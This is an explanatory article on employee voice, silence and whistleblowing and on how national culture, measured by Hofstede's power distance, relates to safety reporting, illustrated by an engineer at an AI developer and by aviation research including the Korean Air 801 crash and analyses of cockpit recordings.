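# Cultural variation in employee voice and its effect on safety reporting at AI developers

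## What counts as speaking up at work, and how do researchers measure culture?

Employee voice is speaking up at work about a problem, concern or idea to someone who could act on it. The term goes back to 1970, when the economist Albert Hirschman used "voice" for attempts to change a bad situation instead of leaving it. Psychologists and management researchers have since run hundreds of studies on when people speak up, but far fewer on whether people speak up less in some countries than in others.

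The second question matters to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they hire from all over the world and depend partly on their own staff to notice when safety work has gone wrong. No known study measures culture and safety reporting together inside one of these companies, so any conclusions about them from older research are inferences.

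In an invented but ordinary case, an engineer in the Bengaluru office of an American AI developer helps run safety tests on a new model that the company plans to release on Thursday. On Tuesday she notices in the logs that one test stopped after about a third of its planned runs, but the draft safety document describes it as complete. She may have misunderstood, since someone senior may have had a good reason to stop the test. She has to decide whether to say anything, and to whom.

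### Voice, silence, escalation and whistleblowing

If an employee tells her manager about a hazard, that is employee voice, and researchers would also call it safety voice. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, reserves the term "upward voice" for remarks to someone in a higher position. Complaining to a friend in the sales team would not count as employee voice, because the friend cannot fix the problem.

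*The role of contextual voice efficacy on employee voice and silence* (Huang, Wilkinson and Barry, 2023) describes employee silence as withholding views about important problems from people who could resolve them. An engineer who missed a problem because she never opened the logs isn't silent in this sense, since she has nothing to withhold. This makes silence hard to measure. When an office files no reports, its staff may be afraid to speak up, or nothing may have gone wrong. People also stay silent for different reasons, including fear, resignation, loyalty to colleagues and self-interest.

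If her manager shrugs off the concern and she writes to the head of safety in California, she is using internal escalation, which means taking a concern past one's immediate manager to someone with more authority in the same organisation. The choice of listener can matter as much as the choice to speak, so Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013), in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, sort voice by the listener's rank and by whether the listener is inside or outside the speaker's unit.

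Whistleblowing is reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger through a special internal channel, to an authority or to the public. For the engineer, that might mean a confidential hotline, a regulator or a journalist. Scholars disagree about whether whistleblowing is a kind of voice. Morrison's 2023 review, also titled *Employee Voice and Silence*, excludes external whistleblowing, while Huang and colleagues count it as "conflictual" voice, alongside hard bargaining by trade unions.

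The disagreement affects what the evidence can show. In a widely used questionnaire, managers report whether an employee "speaks up with ideas for new projects or changes in procedures". Morrison notes that the standard scales do not cover raising misconduct, harassment or fraud. An employee who scores high on such a scale may make many suggestions and still not report that someone cut a test short.

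Researchers partly address this by separating promotive voice, which offers a suggestion ("We should automate these checks next time"), from prohibitive voice, which points out a problem ("The document says we finished this test and we did not"). According to HKUST (2013), listeners readily see the good intention behind a suggestion, but may hear a reported problem as complaining or cynicism and become defensive. The engineer's concern is prohibitive, the riskier kind.

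### Is it safe, and will it do any good?

Before she speaks, the engineer is likely to weigh two things: what might happen to her, and whether anyone will do anything about it.

Amy Edmondson popularised the idea of psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up or admit an error at work without being punished or humiliated. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she studied 51 teams in one manufacturing company and found that teams with more psychological safety did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as asking for help and discussing mistakes. She had earlier found that nurses in a single hospital held very different beliefs about whether it was safe to report errors. One nurse said of drug errors that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", while a nurse on another team said, "You get put on trial!"

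Edmondson also proposed the second condition, that people reveal errors when they believe the team can use the information. Her data did not support this. Once she accounted for psychological safety, a team's confidence in its own abilities had no separate association with learning behaviour. But confidence in a team's abilities is not quite the same as expecting a manager to listen.

Later researchers asked about that expectation more directly. In *Speaking Up in Groups*, Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar (2011) surveyed 253 engineers in 42 work groups at one division of a multinational chemical company in India. They measured each group's shared beliefs about whether speaking up was safe and whether it was effective, and had each group's leader rate how often every member spoke up. Engineers spoke up more in groups with favourable beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for each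 engineer's satisfaction and identification with the group. Using leaders' ratings meant that engineers did not grade their own behaviour, but leaders could not rate what engineers said elsewhere.

Managers shape both beliefs. In *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, Detert and Burris (2007) studied 3,149 crew members and 223 shift managers in a restaurant chain, and found that a boss's openness to input was the leadership trait most consistently related to voice. Staff with open bosses spoke up more, largely because they felt psychologically safer. The effects were modest, with leadership explaining an additional 6 per cent of the differences in voice among crew members. Detert and Burris suspected that this was near the low end of the range, because restaurant staff can easily find similar work elsewhere. It seems plausible that a manager's attitude would matter more to an engineer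 whose job is hard to replace and whose visa may depend on it, but nobody has tested that at an AI developer.

Leaders above the direct boss also matter for escalation. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Trevino, 2010) draws on 89 interviews at a high-tech multinational to examine how these leaders and immediate supervisors affect whether employees think they can speak up.

*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) found that a sense of having an impact relates more strongly to voice, and psychological safety more strongly to silence. An employer that removes fear may therefore reduce deliberate withholding without getting many more people to come forward. SIOP, a professional society for work psychologists, notes some evidence that apathy keeps more people quiet than fear does. A promise of no retaliation addresses an engineer's fear of being harmed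 for raising a concern, but not the doubt that raising it would change anything.

### How a country gets a score

National culture means values and practices that are on average more common in one country than in another. The aspect that researchers most often connect to voice is power distance, the degree to which members of a society or group accept that power is unequally distributed. *The influence of national culture on employee voice*, by McKearney, Prouska and colleagues, adopts the account that national culture shapes a workplace's norms. Employees then use those norms to make the two judgements above, whether voice is safe and whether it is effective, and act accordingly. The paper offers little evidence for this account. The researchers interviewed 30 employees of small and medium-sized firms in London, Bangkok and Abuja, whom they found through professional contacts, and they acknowledge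 that this supports only limited conclusions.

The best-known scores come from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. In BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, Hofstede recalls starting with more than 100,000 questionnaires from IBM subsidiaries in 40 countries. He struggled to make sense of the answers when he compared individual employees, but they made much more sense when he compared the mean answer of each country. To keep the comparison fair, he matched employees in seven occupations across the subsidiaries, comparing, for example, IBM technicians in one country with IBM technicians in another.

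The power distance index combines three questions. The central one, as EBSCO explains, asked how often employees are afraid to express disagreement with their managers. The others asked what style of manager employees had and what style they would like. Hofstede's formula was:

PDI = 135 − 25 × (mean answer on fear) + (% who see their boss as autocratic or paternalistic) − (% who would prefer a consultative boss)

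Answers to the question about fear run from 1 (very frequently afraid) to 5 (very seldom afraid). If a country's mean answer is 3, half the staff see their boss as autocratic or paternalistic, and 40 per cent would like a consultative one, its score is 135 − 75 + 50 − 40 = 70. If the mean answer fell to 2, the score would rise by 25 points.

The constant of 135 is meant to put most countries' scores between 0 and 100. LibreTexts' *Hofstedes dimensions of culture theory* reproduces a table of 50 countries and three regions, in which Austria scores 11, Britain 35, the United States 40, France 68 and India 77. Only the differences between countries' scores are meaningful. Hofstede warns that new surveys of other groups usually reproduce these differences but should not be expected to reproduce the scores themselves.

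Some scores are also based on very few people. The Arab region's power distance score, the seventh highest of 53, comes from 141 IBM employees in seven countries. Hofstede left those countries out of his 1980 book because the samples were too small, and later combined them into one region.

Robert House's GLOBE project surveyed middle managers at local firms in food processing, finance and telecommunications in 62 societies. It asked about each aspect of culture twice, once about how things are in the society and once about how they should be. Each society therefore has a practices score and a values score for power distance, and the two can differ widely. Managers almost everywhere reported more power distance than they wanted. A study that uses a GLOBE score needs to say which one, because an employee who dislikes hierarchy but lives with a lot of it may still keep quiet.

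### What a score cannot say about one person

A country score is an average of many people's answers. Treating India's score of 77 as a fact about the engineer in Bengaluru is the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from figures that describe only the populations they belong to.

The sociologist William Robinson showed in 1950, using American census data, that a correlation across groups can have the opposite sign from the correlation across individuals. Correlation measures how closely two things follow a straight-line relationship, from −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (they rise together perfectly). Across states, the correlation between the share of immigrants and the share of people who could not read was about −0.53, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Across individuals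 it was about +0.12, so immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate. Both figures were correct, and they differed because immigrants had tended to settle in states where most other people could read.

The same could happen with voice. Offices where staff are more deferential on average might raise fewer concerns, while within each office the most deferential people raise the most, perhaps because they follow the reporting procedure exactly. Hofstede accepts this point about his own measures, writing for BBVA OpenMind that questions that correlate across countries usually do not correlate across individuals, and may even correlate in the opposite direction. Critics including McSweeney (2013), in *Fashion founded on a flaw*, go further and doubt that national culture determines behaviour below the national level at all.

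### The employer has a culture too

Organisational culture is the set of shared expectations about conduct inside one employer. Hofstede also studied this, in 20 units of ten Danish and Dutch organisations. According to his summary on BBVA OpenMind, the units differed little in their values but considerably in their daily practices. In units with more open communication, employees expressed opinions more freely in the staff journal. Hofstede concluded that managers can change an organisation's culture, given time and money, but not a nation's. He also cautioned that 20 units from two similar countries are too narrow a base for universal claims.

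In practice the two are hard to separate. The Bengaluru office differs from the California one in its country, but probably also in its managers, its mix of jobs and its distance from whoever decides on releases. If its staff raise fewer concerns, any of these could be the reason. Surveying one company in many countries, as Hofstede did at IBM, removes differences between employers but not between local managers. Much can also vary within one country and one employer. The Indian engineers whom Morrison and colleagues surveyed all worked in one division of one company, yet differences between their groups still predicted who spoke up.

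### Odds ratios and shares of variance

Studies in this area often report odds ratios, which compare the odds of something in two groups. The odds are the number of people who would do it divided by the number who would not. If 60 of 100 people in one office would report a concern, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 40 of 100 would in another office, the odds are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. The odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.67, or about 2.25. People in the first office are 1.5 times as likely to report a concern (60 per cent against 40), not 2.25 times. Odds ratios nearly always sound larger than the difference in likelihood behind them, and the gap is widest when the behaviour is common.

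The share of variance lying between groups is the proportion of the variation in people's answers that comes from differences between group averages, rather than differences among people in the same group. If 10 per cent of the variation in willingness to speak up lies between countries, the other 90 per cent lies among people who share a country. In that case, we can compare a random person from an average country with one from a clearly more outspoken country, whose average is one standard deviation above the mean for countries. If answers follow a bell curve, the person from the outspoken country will be the more willing to speak up about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if the two countries had the same average.

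A country average pools many answers, so it can be precise and still be a poor guide to a single colleague. In a company with thousands of staff, though, even a small gap between country averages could change how many concerns reach headquarters.

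## Do pilots from more hierarchical countries speak up less and crash more often?

Much of the argument about culture and speaking up comes from aviation. Airlines around the world fly the same few types of aircraft with the same ranks on board: a captain in command, a first officer who shares the flying and, on older aircraft, a flight engineer. Cockpit recorders preserve what the crew said before a crash. If deference keeps junior people quiet, a cockpit is a good place to observe it, and accident statistics might show whether it leads to more crashes.

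Pilots from more hierarchical countries express more deferential attitudes on questionnaires, but there is much weaker evidence that they speak up less in flight or crash more often because of it. The best-known example also fits the theory badly.

### What pilots tell researchers about questioning a captain

Merritt and Helmreich (1996), in *Human Factors on the Flight Deck*, asked pilots from the United States, the Philippines and Taiwan 20 questions about how crews work together. They asked the same questions of flight attendants from the United States, Hong Kong, Japan, Korea, Thailand, Singapore and Taiwan. Only the United States and Taiwan had both pilots and flight attendants in the sample, so a difference between, for example, Filipino pilots and Japanese flight attendants could come from the job as easily as from the country.

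Ashleigh Merritt, a psychologist at the University of Texas, then used survey data from 9,400 male airline pilots in 19 countries to test whether Hofstede's country scores, which came from IBM staff, would reappear in a different profession. They largely did. The two sets of scores correlated at .87 for power distance and .96 for individualism, which is roughly how far people put their own goals ahead of their group's. A correlation of .87 means that Hofstede's scores account for about three quarters of the variation in power distance among the 19 groups of pilots. Merritt got these correlations by using different questions in place of Hofstede's. His own questions and formulas produced a weaker match.

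*Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, a broader account of the Texas research by Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues, describes the power distance questions. Pilots rated statements that juniors should not question their superiors' decisions or actions, and statements about whether a leader should consult or command. On a scale from 0 to 100, pilots from Morocco, the Philippines, Taiwan and Brazil accepted hierarchy most, and those from Ireland, Denmark and Norway least. Korean pilots ranked sixth highest of the 22 groups and American pilots sixth lowest. Even the most deferential groups averaged no higher than about the middle of the scale.

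These surveys measured attitudes and did not observe whether pilots challenged their captains. A first officer's view on whether juniors should question captains may not predict whether he speaks up when he sees a hill ahead. Pilots' views of themselves may also be unreliable. In the same research, many pilots in many countries said that an emergency does not impair their decisions, which Helmreich and his co-workers considered unrealistic. *The Persistence of Safety Silence* (Perkins, 2022) surveyed 822 airline pilots, two thirds of whom admitted hesitating to raise a safety concern between one and ten times a year when flying as first officer. Cockpit recordings are closer to behaviour, and researchers have analysed 172 transcripts of them.

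The surveys also found large gaps between employers. The share of pilots who believed that someone would act on their safety suggestions was 68 per cent at one airline and 19 per cent at another. Helmreich and colleagues concluded that no national culture is good or bad for safety in itself, since collectivist crews may find teamwork easier even if they also defer more. They did think some organisations actively discourage safety efforts.

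### Do hierarchical countries have more accidents?

A 1993 Boeing study found higher accident rates in countries with high power distance and lower rates in individualist countries. Soeters and Boer (2000), in *Culture and flight safety in military aviation*, looked for the same pattern in the air forces of 14 NATO countries, using losses per 10,000 flying hours. Loss rates were higher for air forces from countries with high power distance or high uncertainty avoidance (a preference for fixed rules over ambiguity), and lower for those from individualist countries. The results were similar after they adjusted for the share of accidents caused by mechanical failure.

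Comparing members of one alliance removes some differences in doctrine, but not differences in budgets, aircraft or flying hours per pilot. With only 14 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and one or two air forces with unusually bad luck can change it a lot.

The most direct test of the theory for ordinary flying is Enomoto and Geisler (2017), in *Culture and Plane Crashes*. They counted accidents in 68 countries from 1970 to 2012 and fitted an equation with four ingredients: number of flights, income per head, severe weather and one of Hofstede's scores. With power distance as the score, and rounding their figures, the result was:

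Accidents = −2.1 + 5 × (millions of flights) − 0.6 × (income per head in thousands of dollars) + 3 × (inches of precipitation in freezing months) + 0.5 × (power distance score)

Enomoto and Geisler found that power distance was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Individualism was also significant, with the opposite sign, when they used it in place of power distance. Uncertainty avoidance and weather were not significant. They concluded that culture still matters after allowing for wealth and weather.

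Strangely, the equation adds about five accidents over 43 years for every ten points of power distance, whatever the size of a country's aviation industry. South Korea scores 60 and the United States 40, so with the American score South Korea should have had ten fewer accidents, out of a total of only 15. With the Korean score, the United States would go from 1,335 accidents to 1,345. The United States also made 298 million of the flights, ten times as many as Britain, the next busiest country, so it largely determines the equation's adjustment for flights.

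Power distance also adds little to the fit. The equation explains 92.4 per cent of the variation in accident counts with power distance, and 92.1 per cent with uncertainty avoidance, which had no detectable effect. Nearly all of the explained variation comes from countries with more flights having more accidents.

The controls are the bigger problem. Income per head stands in for airports, maintenance, training, the age of the fleet and the quality of the regulator. Enomoto and Geisler justified this by showing that income rises with spending on airports, but in their own data its correlation is only 0.14 with investment and 0.05 with maintenance. Their weather measure is zero for most of the tropics, so it misses monsoons. The equation omits terrain, although Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, which the Andes run through, have some of the highest accident rates in the data. The paper also counts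 accidents involving military transports and corporate jets but only airline departures as flights, which inflates the rate wherever non-airline flying is common.

Their full published data table shows how loosely the two are related. The countries below show the spread but are not a representative sample.

| Country | Power distance | Income per head | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
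| Malaysia | 104 | $16,136 | 0.8 |
| Philippines | 94 | $4,562 | 27.0 |
| Qatar | 80 | $128,224 | 2.8 |
| Sudan | 80 | $2,475 | 135.4 |
| Singapore | 74 | $52,759 | 2.2 |
| South Korea | 60 | $20,810 | 2.6 |
| United States | 40 | $44,806 | 4.5 |
| Canada | 39 | $35,673 | 13.8 |
| Britain | 35 | $30,949 | 4.4 |
| Costa Rica | 35 | $9,886 | 25.4 |

Malaysia has the highest power distance score of all 68 countries and a lower accident rate than all but three of them. Costa Rica has the same score as Britain but almost six times the accident rate. Qatar and Sudan share a score because eleven Arab countries in the full data have Hofstede's single figure for the region.

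A crude check is to compare only rich countries, where money explains less of the difference in accident rates. Income averaged more than $30,000 a head in 21 countries. The seven with a power distance score of 60 or more had a median of 3.0 accidents per million flights, while the other fourteen, which all score 54 or less, had a median of 3.8. This is weak evidence, because there are only 21 countries and three of them use the Arab score. But if deference in the cockpit caused many crashes, one would expect some sign of it here.

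Hutchins, Holder and Pérez (2002), in *Culture and Flight Deck Operations*, a report for Boeing, argued that aviation depends on national infrastructure, including regulators, weather forecasting, navigation equipment and the postal service that delivers charts to pilots. Poor countries may have more crashes because they cannot pay for all of it. Hofstede's power distance scores are high in many poor countries, so a study that measures infrastructure badly will attribute some of its effect to culture.

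None of these studies measured whether anyone spoke up, so even a sound correlation between power distance and crashes would not show whether first officers' silence was the reason.

### The last minutes of Korean Air 801

On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 from Seoul hit Nimitz Hill while approaching Guam at night, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (2000), records in detail what each crew member said.

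The glideslope, the radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway, was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps. They had to stay above 2,000 feet until one marker, then above 1,440 feet until they passed a beacon on Nimitz Hill, and then above 560 feet until they saw the runway. The beacon stood 3.3 nautical miles short of the airport. The captain expected good visibility, gave only a short briefing and did not go through the steps. About 20 minutes before the crash, he had said he was sleepy.

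Two and a half minutes before impact, the flight engineer asked whether the glideslope was working. The captain replied, "yes, yes, it's working." Five seconds later the first officer said "not useable", and an unidentified voice then said that the glideslope was incorrect. The captain accepted the correction, remarked that the glideslope was not good that day, and asked for the altitude setting for an approach without it.

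But the captain asked for that lower altitude too early, and the aircraft sank through 2,000 feet almost two miles before it should have. Nobody objected. About 53 seconds before impact he asked for 560 feet, again too early, and the first officer replied "set". Forty seconds before impact the captain asked again whether the glideslope was working, and the recording contains no answer.

Twelve seconds before impact, an automatic voice warned that the aircraft had reached its minimum height, and then that it was descending too fast. The first officer dismissed the second warning, saying "sink rate okay", while the aircraft was dropping at 1,400 feet a minute. Six seconds before impact he said "let's make a missed approach", meaning that they should abandon the landing and climb away. He repeated the call a second later, and the flight engineer said "go around". The captain also said "go around"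 and added power, but he raised the nose too gently. The investigators calculated that the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if it had begun climbing at the twelve-second warning. With an aggressive climb at the first officer's call, it might just have cleared the hill.

Korean Air's procedures required the first officer to challenge the captain's errors, but he did not challenge the early descents. The NTSB could not determine why and offered three possible explanations. The first officer and flight engineer may not have been prepared to monitor the approach, because the captain had hardly briefed them on it. They may not have noticed his errors, perhaps because they made the same ones. Or they may have been unwilling to confront him.

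Only the third would count as employee silence, and there is a good deal of evidence for the other two. In Korean Air's simulator sessions, the distance beacon had always been at the airport itself, so a crew that relied on its training could have believed it was more than three miles closer to the runway than it was. Investigators also found an out-of-date chart in the cockpit, which the first officer was probably using. A little over four months earlier, an instructor had criticised his control of altitude on this kind of approach. He also answered an alarm with "sink rate okay", which suggests he had missed the danger rather than seen it and been too polite to mention it.

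Investigators officially attributed the crash to the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to monitor and cross-check him. They listed his fatigue and Korean Air's inadequate training as contributing factors. They also blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for deliberately restricting a ground system at Guam that warns controllers about low aircraft and could have given 64 seconds' notice. FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) reproduces all 36 of the investigators' findings, none of which mentions Korean culture, hierarchy or deference.

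### Malcolm Gladwell's explanation and the objections to it

Malcolm Gladwell's 2008 book *Outliers* made the crash of Korean Air 801 famous as an accident caused by culture. Gladwell argued that most crashes come from failures of teamwork and communication, and that co-pilots from countries with high power distance tend to use "mitigated speech", softened language that avoids giving offence. In his account, a co-pilot who should say "climb now" only hints at the danger, and the captain misses the hint. For example, he took the Korean Air first officer's question, "don't you think it rains more?", as a veiled warning about the approach.

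The timeline makes that reading hard to accept. The first officer asked the question 18 minutes before the crash, while the aircraft was still descending from cruising altitude. If the question was a hint, the captain acted on it: he told the first officer to request a detour around the weather, and the controller approved it half a minute later. In the critical minutes, the first officer contradicted the captain about the glideslope in two words and then twice called for a missed approach in plain terms. Mitigated speech, which means softening what one says, does not explain why he said nothing about the early descents.

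The first officer objected to landing six seconds before the crash, and the captain agreed. Wikipedia's *Intercultural and Plane Crashes*, which a University of Kansas textbook reprints, simplifies the story further by describing a captain who chose to land despite the junior officer's disagreements.

First officers also fail to challenge captains in the United States, which has one of the lowest power distance scores. The NTSB studied 37 major accidents involving US airline crews between 1978 and 1990, and in more than 80 per cent of them the captain was flying while the first officer monitored. Captains and first officers usually share the flying fairly evenly, so this suggests that errors are more dangerous when the junior person has to catch them. The investigators noted that a first officer may worry that questioning a decision will look like a challenge to the captain's authority. According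 to a US report on a 2009 accident, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, investigators still kept finding pilots who did not question each other.

Other critics object to any use of Hofstede's scores in aviation. Hutchins and his co-authors called it essentialism, which means treating culture as a fixed quality that people carry around and act out. Mumaw and Holder (2002), in *What Do Cultural Dimensions Reveal about Flight Deck Operations?*, took up that criticism from within the industry. Merritt and Maurino (2004), in *Cross-Cultural Factors in Aviation Safety*, argue that the risk arises where people from one culture have to work with people, equipment or procedures from another. Since the United States and Western Europe dominate the industry, pilots from elsewhere do most of the adapting. On this view, a Korean crew may have a harder job than an American one without being any more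 deferential.

The cultural explanation does have some support. Korean Air's director of academic flight training testified that the airline had found it difficult to teach some first officers and flight engineers to challenge the captain. According to *Crossing Cultures* (Werfelman, 2015), US investigators also named deference to authority in their report on a later crash with a Korean crew, Asiana's at San Francisco in 2013. Deference may well have played some part in the Korean Air 801 crash, but we cannot tell from the record how much, and the other causes it documents are enough to explain the crash.

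### How Korean Air's safety record changed

Korean Air lost six aircraft in accidents from 1989 through 1998, a rate of 4.79 per million departures. Delta's rate was 0.10 and US Airways' was 0.67. Japan Airlines and All Nippon Airways lost none, although Japan's power distance score of 54 is not far below South Korea's.

Asiana, the other large South Korean airline, lost one aircraft, a rate of 1.74. Its crews came from the same country as Korean Air's, and it had the same regulator. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Asiana flew much less. At Korean Air's rate, it would have lost fewer than three aircraft on average, with about a one in four chance of losing one or none.

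Korean Air had more accidents after Guam, and in October 1998 the South Korean government ordered it to suspend 138 domestic flights a week for six months. The government also required captains of large aircraft to have more experience and stopped the airline from starting new first officers on those aircraft, as the first officer of Korean Air 801 had. The airline responded by planning to spend more than $100 million on safety over two years. In April 1999 one of its cargo flights crashed in Shanghai, and Delta, Air Canada and Air France suspended their partnerships with it. Korean Air's president resigned that month under government criticism.

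According to the NTSB, the new management made many changes quickly. It hired an outside company, FlightSafetyBoeing, to run simulator training, which began to cover unusual approaches like the one at Guam. It restricted landings in bad conditions at five Korean airports, rewrote its manuals and prepared new limits on working hours. It had already adopted what it called more objective criteria for promotion. It also planned to replace its crew resource management course, which trains crews to share information and catch each other's errors, with one developed by Delta. The first officer of Korean Air 801 had never attended the old course.

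Two of the changes bear directly on speaking up. The airline planned a confidential system for pilots to report errors and concerns to the chief pilot without fear of reprisal. It also sent every captain to seminars that redefined their authority but did not clearly reduce it, teaching that the captain "serves as the first, and last, line of quality assurance".

Korean Air had one more fatal crash in December 1999, when a cargo aircraft went down after taking off from Stansted, in England, killing its four crew. The airline then went more than two decades without another.

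Gladwell gives much of the credit to the airline's insistence on English in the cockpit, which he thought freed pilots from Korean forms of address that mark rank. Korean Air did plan a compulsory 30-day English course, but it was one measure among a dozen or more, and most of the others had nothing to do with deference. They were introduced together, so nobody can separate their effects. The timing does suggest that the decisive changes were ones an employer and a regulator could make, since South Korea did not become a less hierarchical country in two years. For crews that mix nationalities, *Cockpit Culture Clash* (Pierobon, 2026) similarly recommends building a professional culture strong enough to override national habits.

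## What do cockpit recordings show about speaking up and being heard?

Unlike the studies of crash rates, cockpit transcripts record whether anyone spoke up. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed transcripts from 172 accidents and found that someone in the crew raised a hazard in all but two. Junior crew at airlines from more hierarchical countries raised hazards somewhat less often than juniors elsewhere, but their captains were no worse at responding.

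### Turning transcripts into numbers

By January 2018 the researchers had collected 372 transcripts from three online databases. They dropped duplicates, files they could not retrieve and transcripts not in English. The remaining 172 transcripts cover accidents between 1962 and 2018 that killed 11,001 people, roughly 15 per cent of all deaths in commercial and corporate aviation in that period. The airlines came from 42 countries, with power distance scores from 11 to 104. The main analysis used only the words of captains, first officers and flight engineers, which came to 14,128 turns of speech. A turn is everything one person says before someone else speaks.

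Research assistants read each turn and marked it as safety voice if the speaker raised a danger or expressed concern. Reading out a checklist did not count unless the speaker also voiced a worry. For example, they marked a turn as safety voice when the first officer on a Surinam Airways flight told the captain "you look like you're high".

They then read the next three turns for safety listening, the term researchers use for how others respond to safety voice. Immediate action scored 2, spoken agreement 1, no response 0, and disagreement or another negative reply −1. Each flight's listening score was the average of these. *Cockpit voice recorder transcript data* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021), which makes the whole dataset public, reports that the assistants trained on practice transcripts and discussed their disagreements with the lead researcher.

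### Almost every crew said something

On average, crews raised a hazard in 14 per cent of their speaking turns. Nobody raised a hazard on two flights, Air India 182, which was destroyed by a bomb, and TAM 3054. Excluding those two flights and a few very short transcripts, the share ranged from 1 per cent on Asiana 214, which crashed in San Francisco in 2013, to 67 per cent on PSA 182.

Crew members often spoke up too late or when it could not help. The co-pilot of a US Air Force aircraft remarked "lot of birds here" and the captain agreed, but the crew did not react in time and 24 people died. On SAS 751, the first officer reported engine trouble several times, but ice from the wings had already entered the engines and the crew could not repair them.

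Noort and colleagues concluded that earlier research was wrong to treat silence about safety concerns as the central problem. They compared their result with an earlier estimate that people raise only about 44 per cent of their safety concerns, and argued that fear of dying makes crews more outspoken.

However, 44 per cent is the estimated share of concerns that crews raise, whereas 170 out of 172 is the share of flights on which someone raised at least one. If a crew has ten concerns and raises each independently with a probability of 0.44, it has a 1 − 0.56^10, or 99.7 per cent, chance of raising at least one. With five concerns, the chance is still about 94 per cent. Nearly every crew can therefore speak up at least once even if crews keep quiet about more than half of their concerns. Korean Air 801 would count as a flight on which the crew spoke up, because they corrected the captain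 about the glideslope, although nobody mentioned that he was descending too early.

### Whether anyone listened

Most of the 1,090 responses the assistants coded were favourable. The average score was 0.89, close to the score for spoken agreement. In 82 accidents every response was favourable, and in 33 the crew repeatedly listened badly.

Some of the clearest examples of bad listening come from American airlines, although the United States has a low power distance score. On TWA 514 the first officer complained, "I hate the altitude jumping around." The captain, who was trying to see the ground, did not respond, and the aircraft hit a mountain. On Kalitta 808 the flight engineer twice warned that the aircraft was flying too slowly while the captain looked for a strobe light on the ground. When the stall warning sounded, the captain said, "I got it, back off," and the aircraft stalled and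 crashed.

Noort and colleagues report that flights with worse listening also had less safety voice, but listening accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation. They describe this as poor listening reducing later voice, but their analysis compared whole transcripts, so it does not show which came first. They also suggest that good listening may reduce voice, because a first officer whose captain responds does not have to repeat himself. Both effects may occur, which makes the overall correlation hard to interpret.

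They also report that juniors got worse responses than captains did. The published statistics for this comparison are inconsistent. The printed test result implies a p-value of about 0.25, which is far from significant, but the paper gives 0.002. This may be a misprint, but the finding deserves less weight until someone reruns the analysis on the public data.

A deeper problem with the scoring is that it treats disagreement as the worst response. A captain who correctly explains why the first officer is mistaken scores lower than one who ignores him. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) dropped that assumption when they analysed 45 crashes and near misses in *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*. In their account, good listeners engage with the concern by acting on it, declining it for a reason, asking about it or adding information. Poor listeners dismiss it or only appear to take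 it in. Open dismissal, like the Kalitta captain's, was rare. Listeners more often passed over the concern without considering it.

In 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco at night lined up with a taxiway full of waiting aircraft instead of the runway. They saw unexpected lights and asked the controller to confirm that they could land. The controller promptly replied that nobody else was on the runway. This was true but did not address the lights, and it left both the crew and the controller believing that all was well. Then a pilot on the taxiway asked over the radio where the aircraft was going, and the controller told the crew to climb away.

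Researchers have since developed a more reliable way to code these responses. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (2025) reports agreement between coders of 0.80 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Pandolfo's *Safety listening* (2025) applied the tool to 412 incidents and found that good listening helped teams recover an accurate picture of their situation, and that incidents were less severe when they did.

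### Power distance changed who spoke

Power distance made no detectable difference to how often crew members raised hazards when the researchers pooled captains and juniors. When they analysed the two groups separately, each extra point on Hofstede's power distance index was associated with 0.8% lower odds that a junior would raise a hazard in a given turn and 0.6% higher odds that a captain would.

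These numbers look tiny because one point is a tiny difference. Over 50 points, about the gap between Austria (11) and South Korea (60), the effect multiplies 50 times:

0.992^50 ≈ 0.67

The junior's odds fall by a third (to 0.67 times their original value), while captains' odds rise by about a third (1.006^50 ≈ 1.35).

Noort and colleagues describe juniors as 1.494 times "less likely" to speak up, but the figure refers to odds. If a junior raises a hazard in 14 of every 100 turns, the crew average, cutting the odds by a third lowers that to about 10. A captain starting from the same 14 would rise to about 18. The United States (40) and South Korea differ by only 20 points on power distance, and over that gap the junior's figure would fall from 14 to about 12.

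Both effects are only just statistically significant (p = .034 and .036). If they are real, hierarchy mainly changes who mentions a hazard, which still matters because a captain cannot point out a mistake he has not noticed.

The paper also fits a curve to the overall share of turns that raise hazards. Oddly, the curve gives about 17 per cent at the American score, 12 per cent at the South Korean score and 47 per cent at Malaysia's score of 104. There are probably too few flights from countries with extreme scores to say much about them.

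The researchers had expected captains in hierarchical countries to respond worse when a junior spoke up, and juniors to say less as a result. They found no sign of this. The correlation between power distance and the response to juniors was −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. A first officer could still have learned on earlier flights to expect a rebuff from captains, and the recordings would not show that.

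Power distance was more strongly related to how investigators explained the accident. Each extra point raised the odds that they attributed it partly to poor interaction within the crew by 3.1 per cent, so a 50-point difference multiplied the odds by about 4.6. Crews from hierarchical countries may work together less well, but investigators who expect deference in a Korean or Colombian cockpit may also be quicker to find it.

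### What crash recordings leave out

Every flight in the 2021 study ended in an accident, which makes speaking up look less useful than it is. Suppose 100 crews face the same mistake. On 80 flights the first officer speaks up in time, and 75 of those crews recover. On the other 20 the first officer stays silent, and all 20 crews crash. A researcher with recordings of only the 25 crashes would find five cases where speaking up failed and none where it worked.

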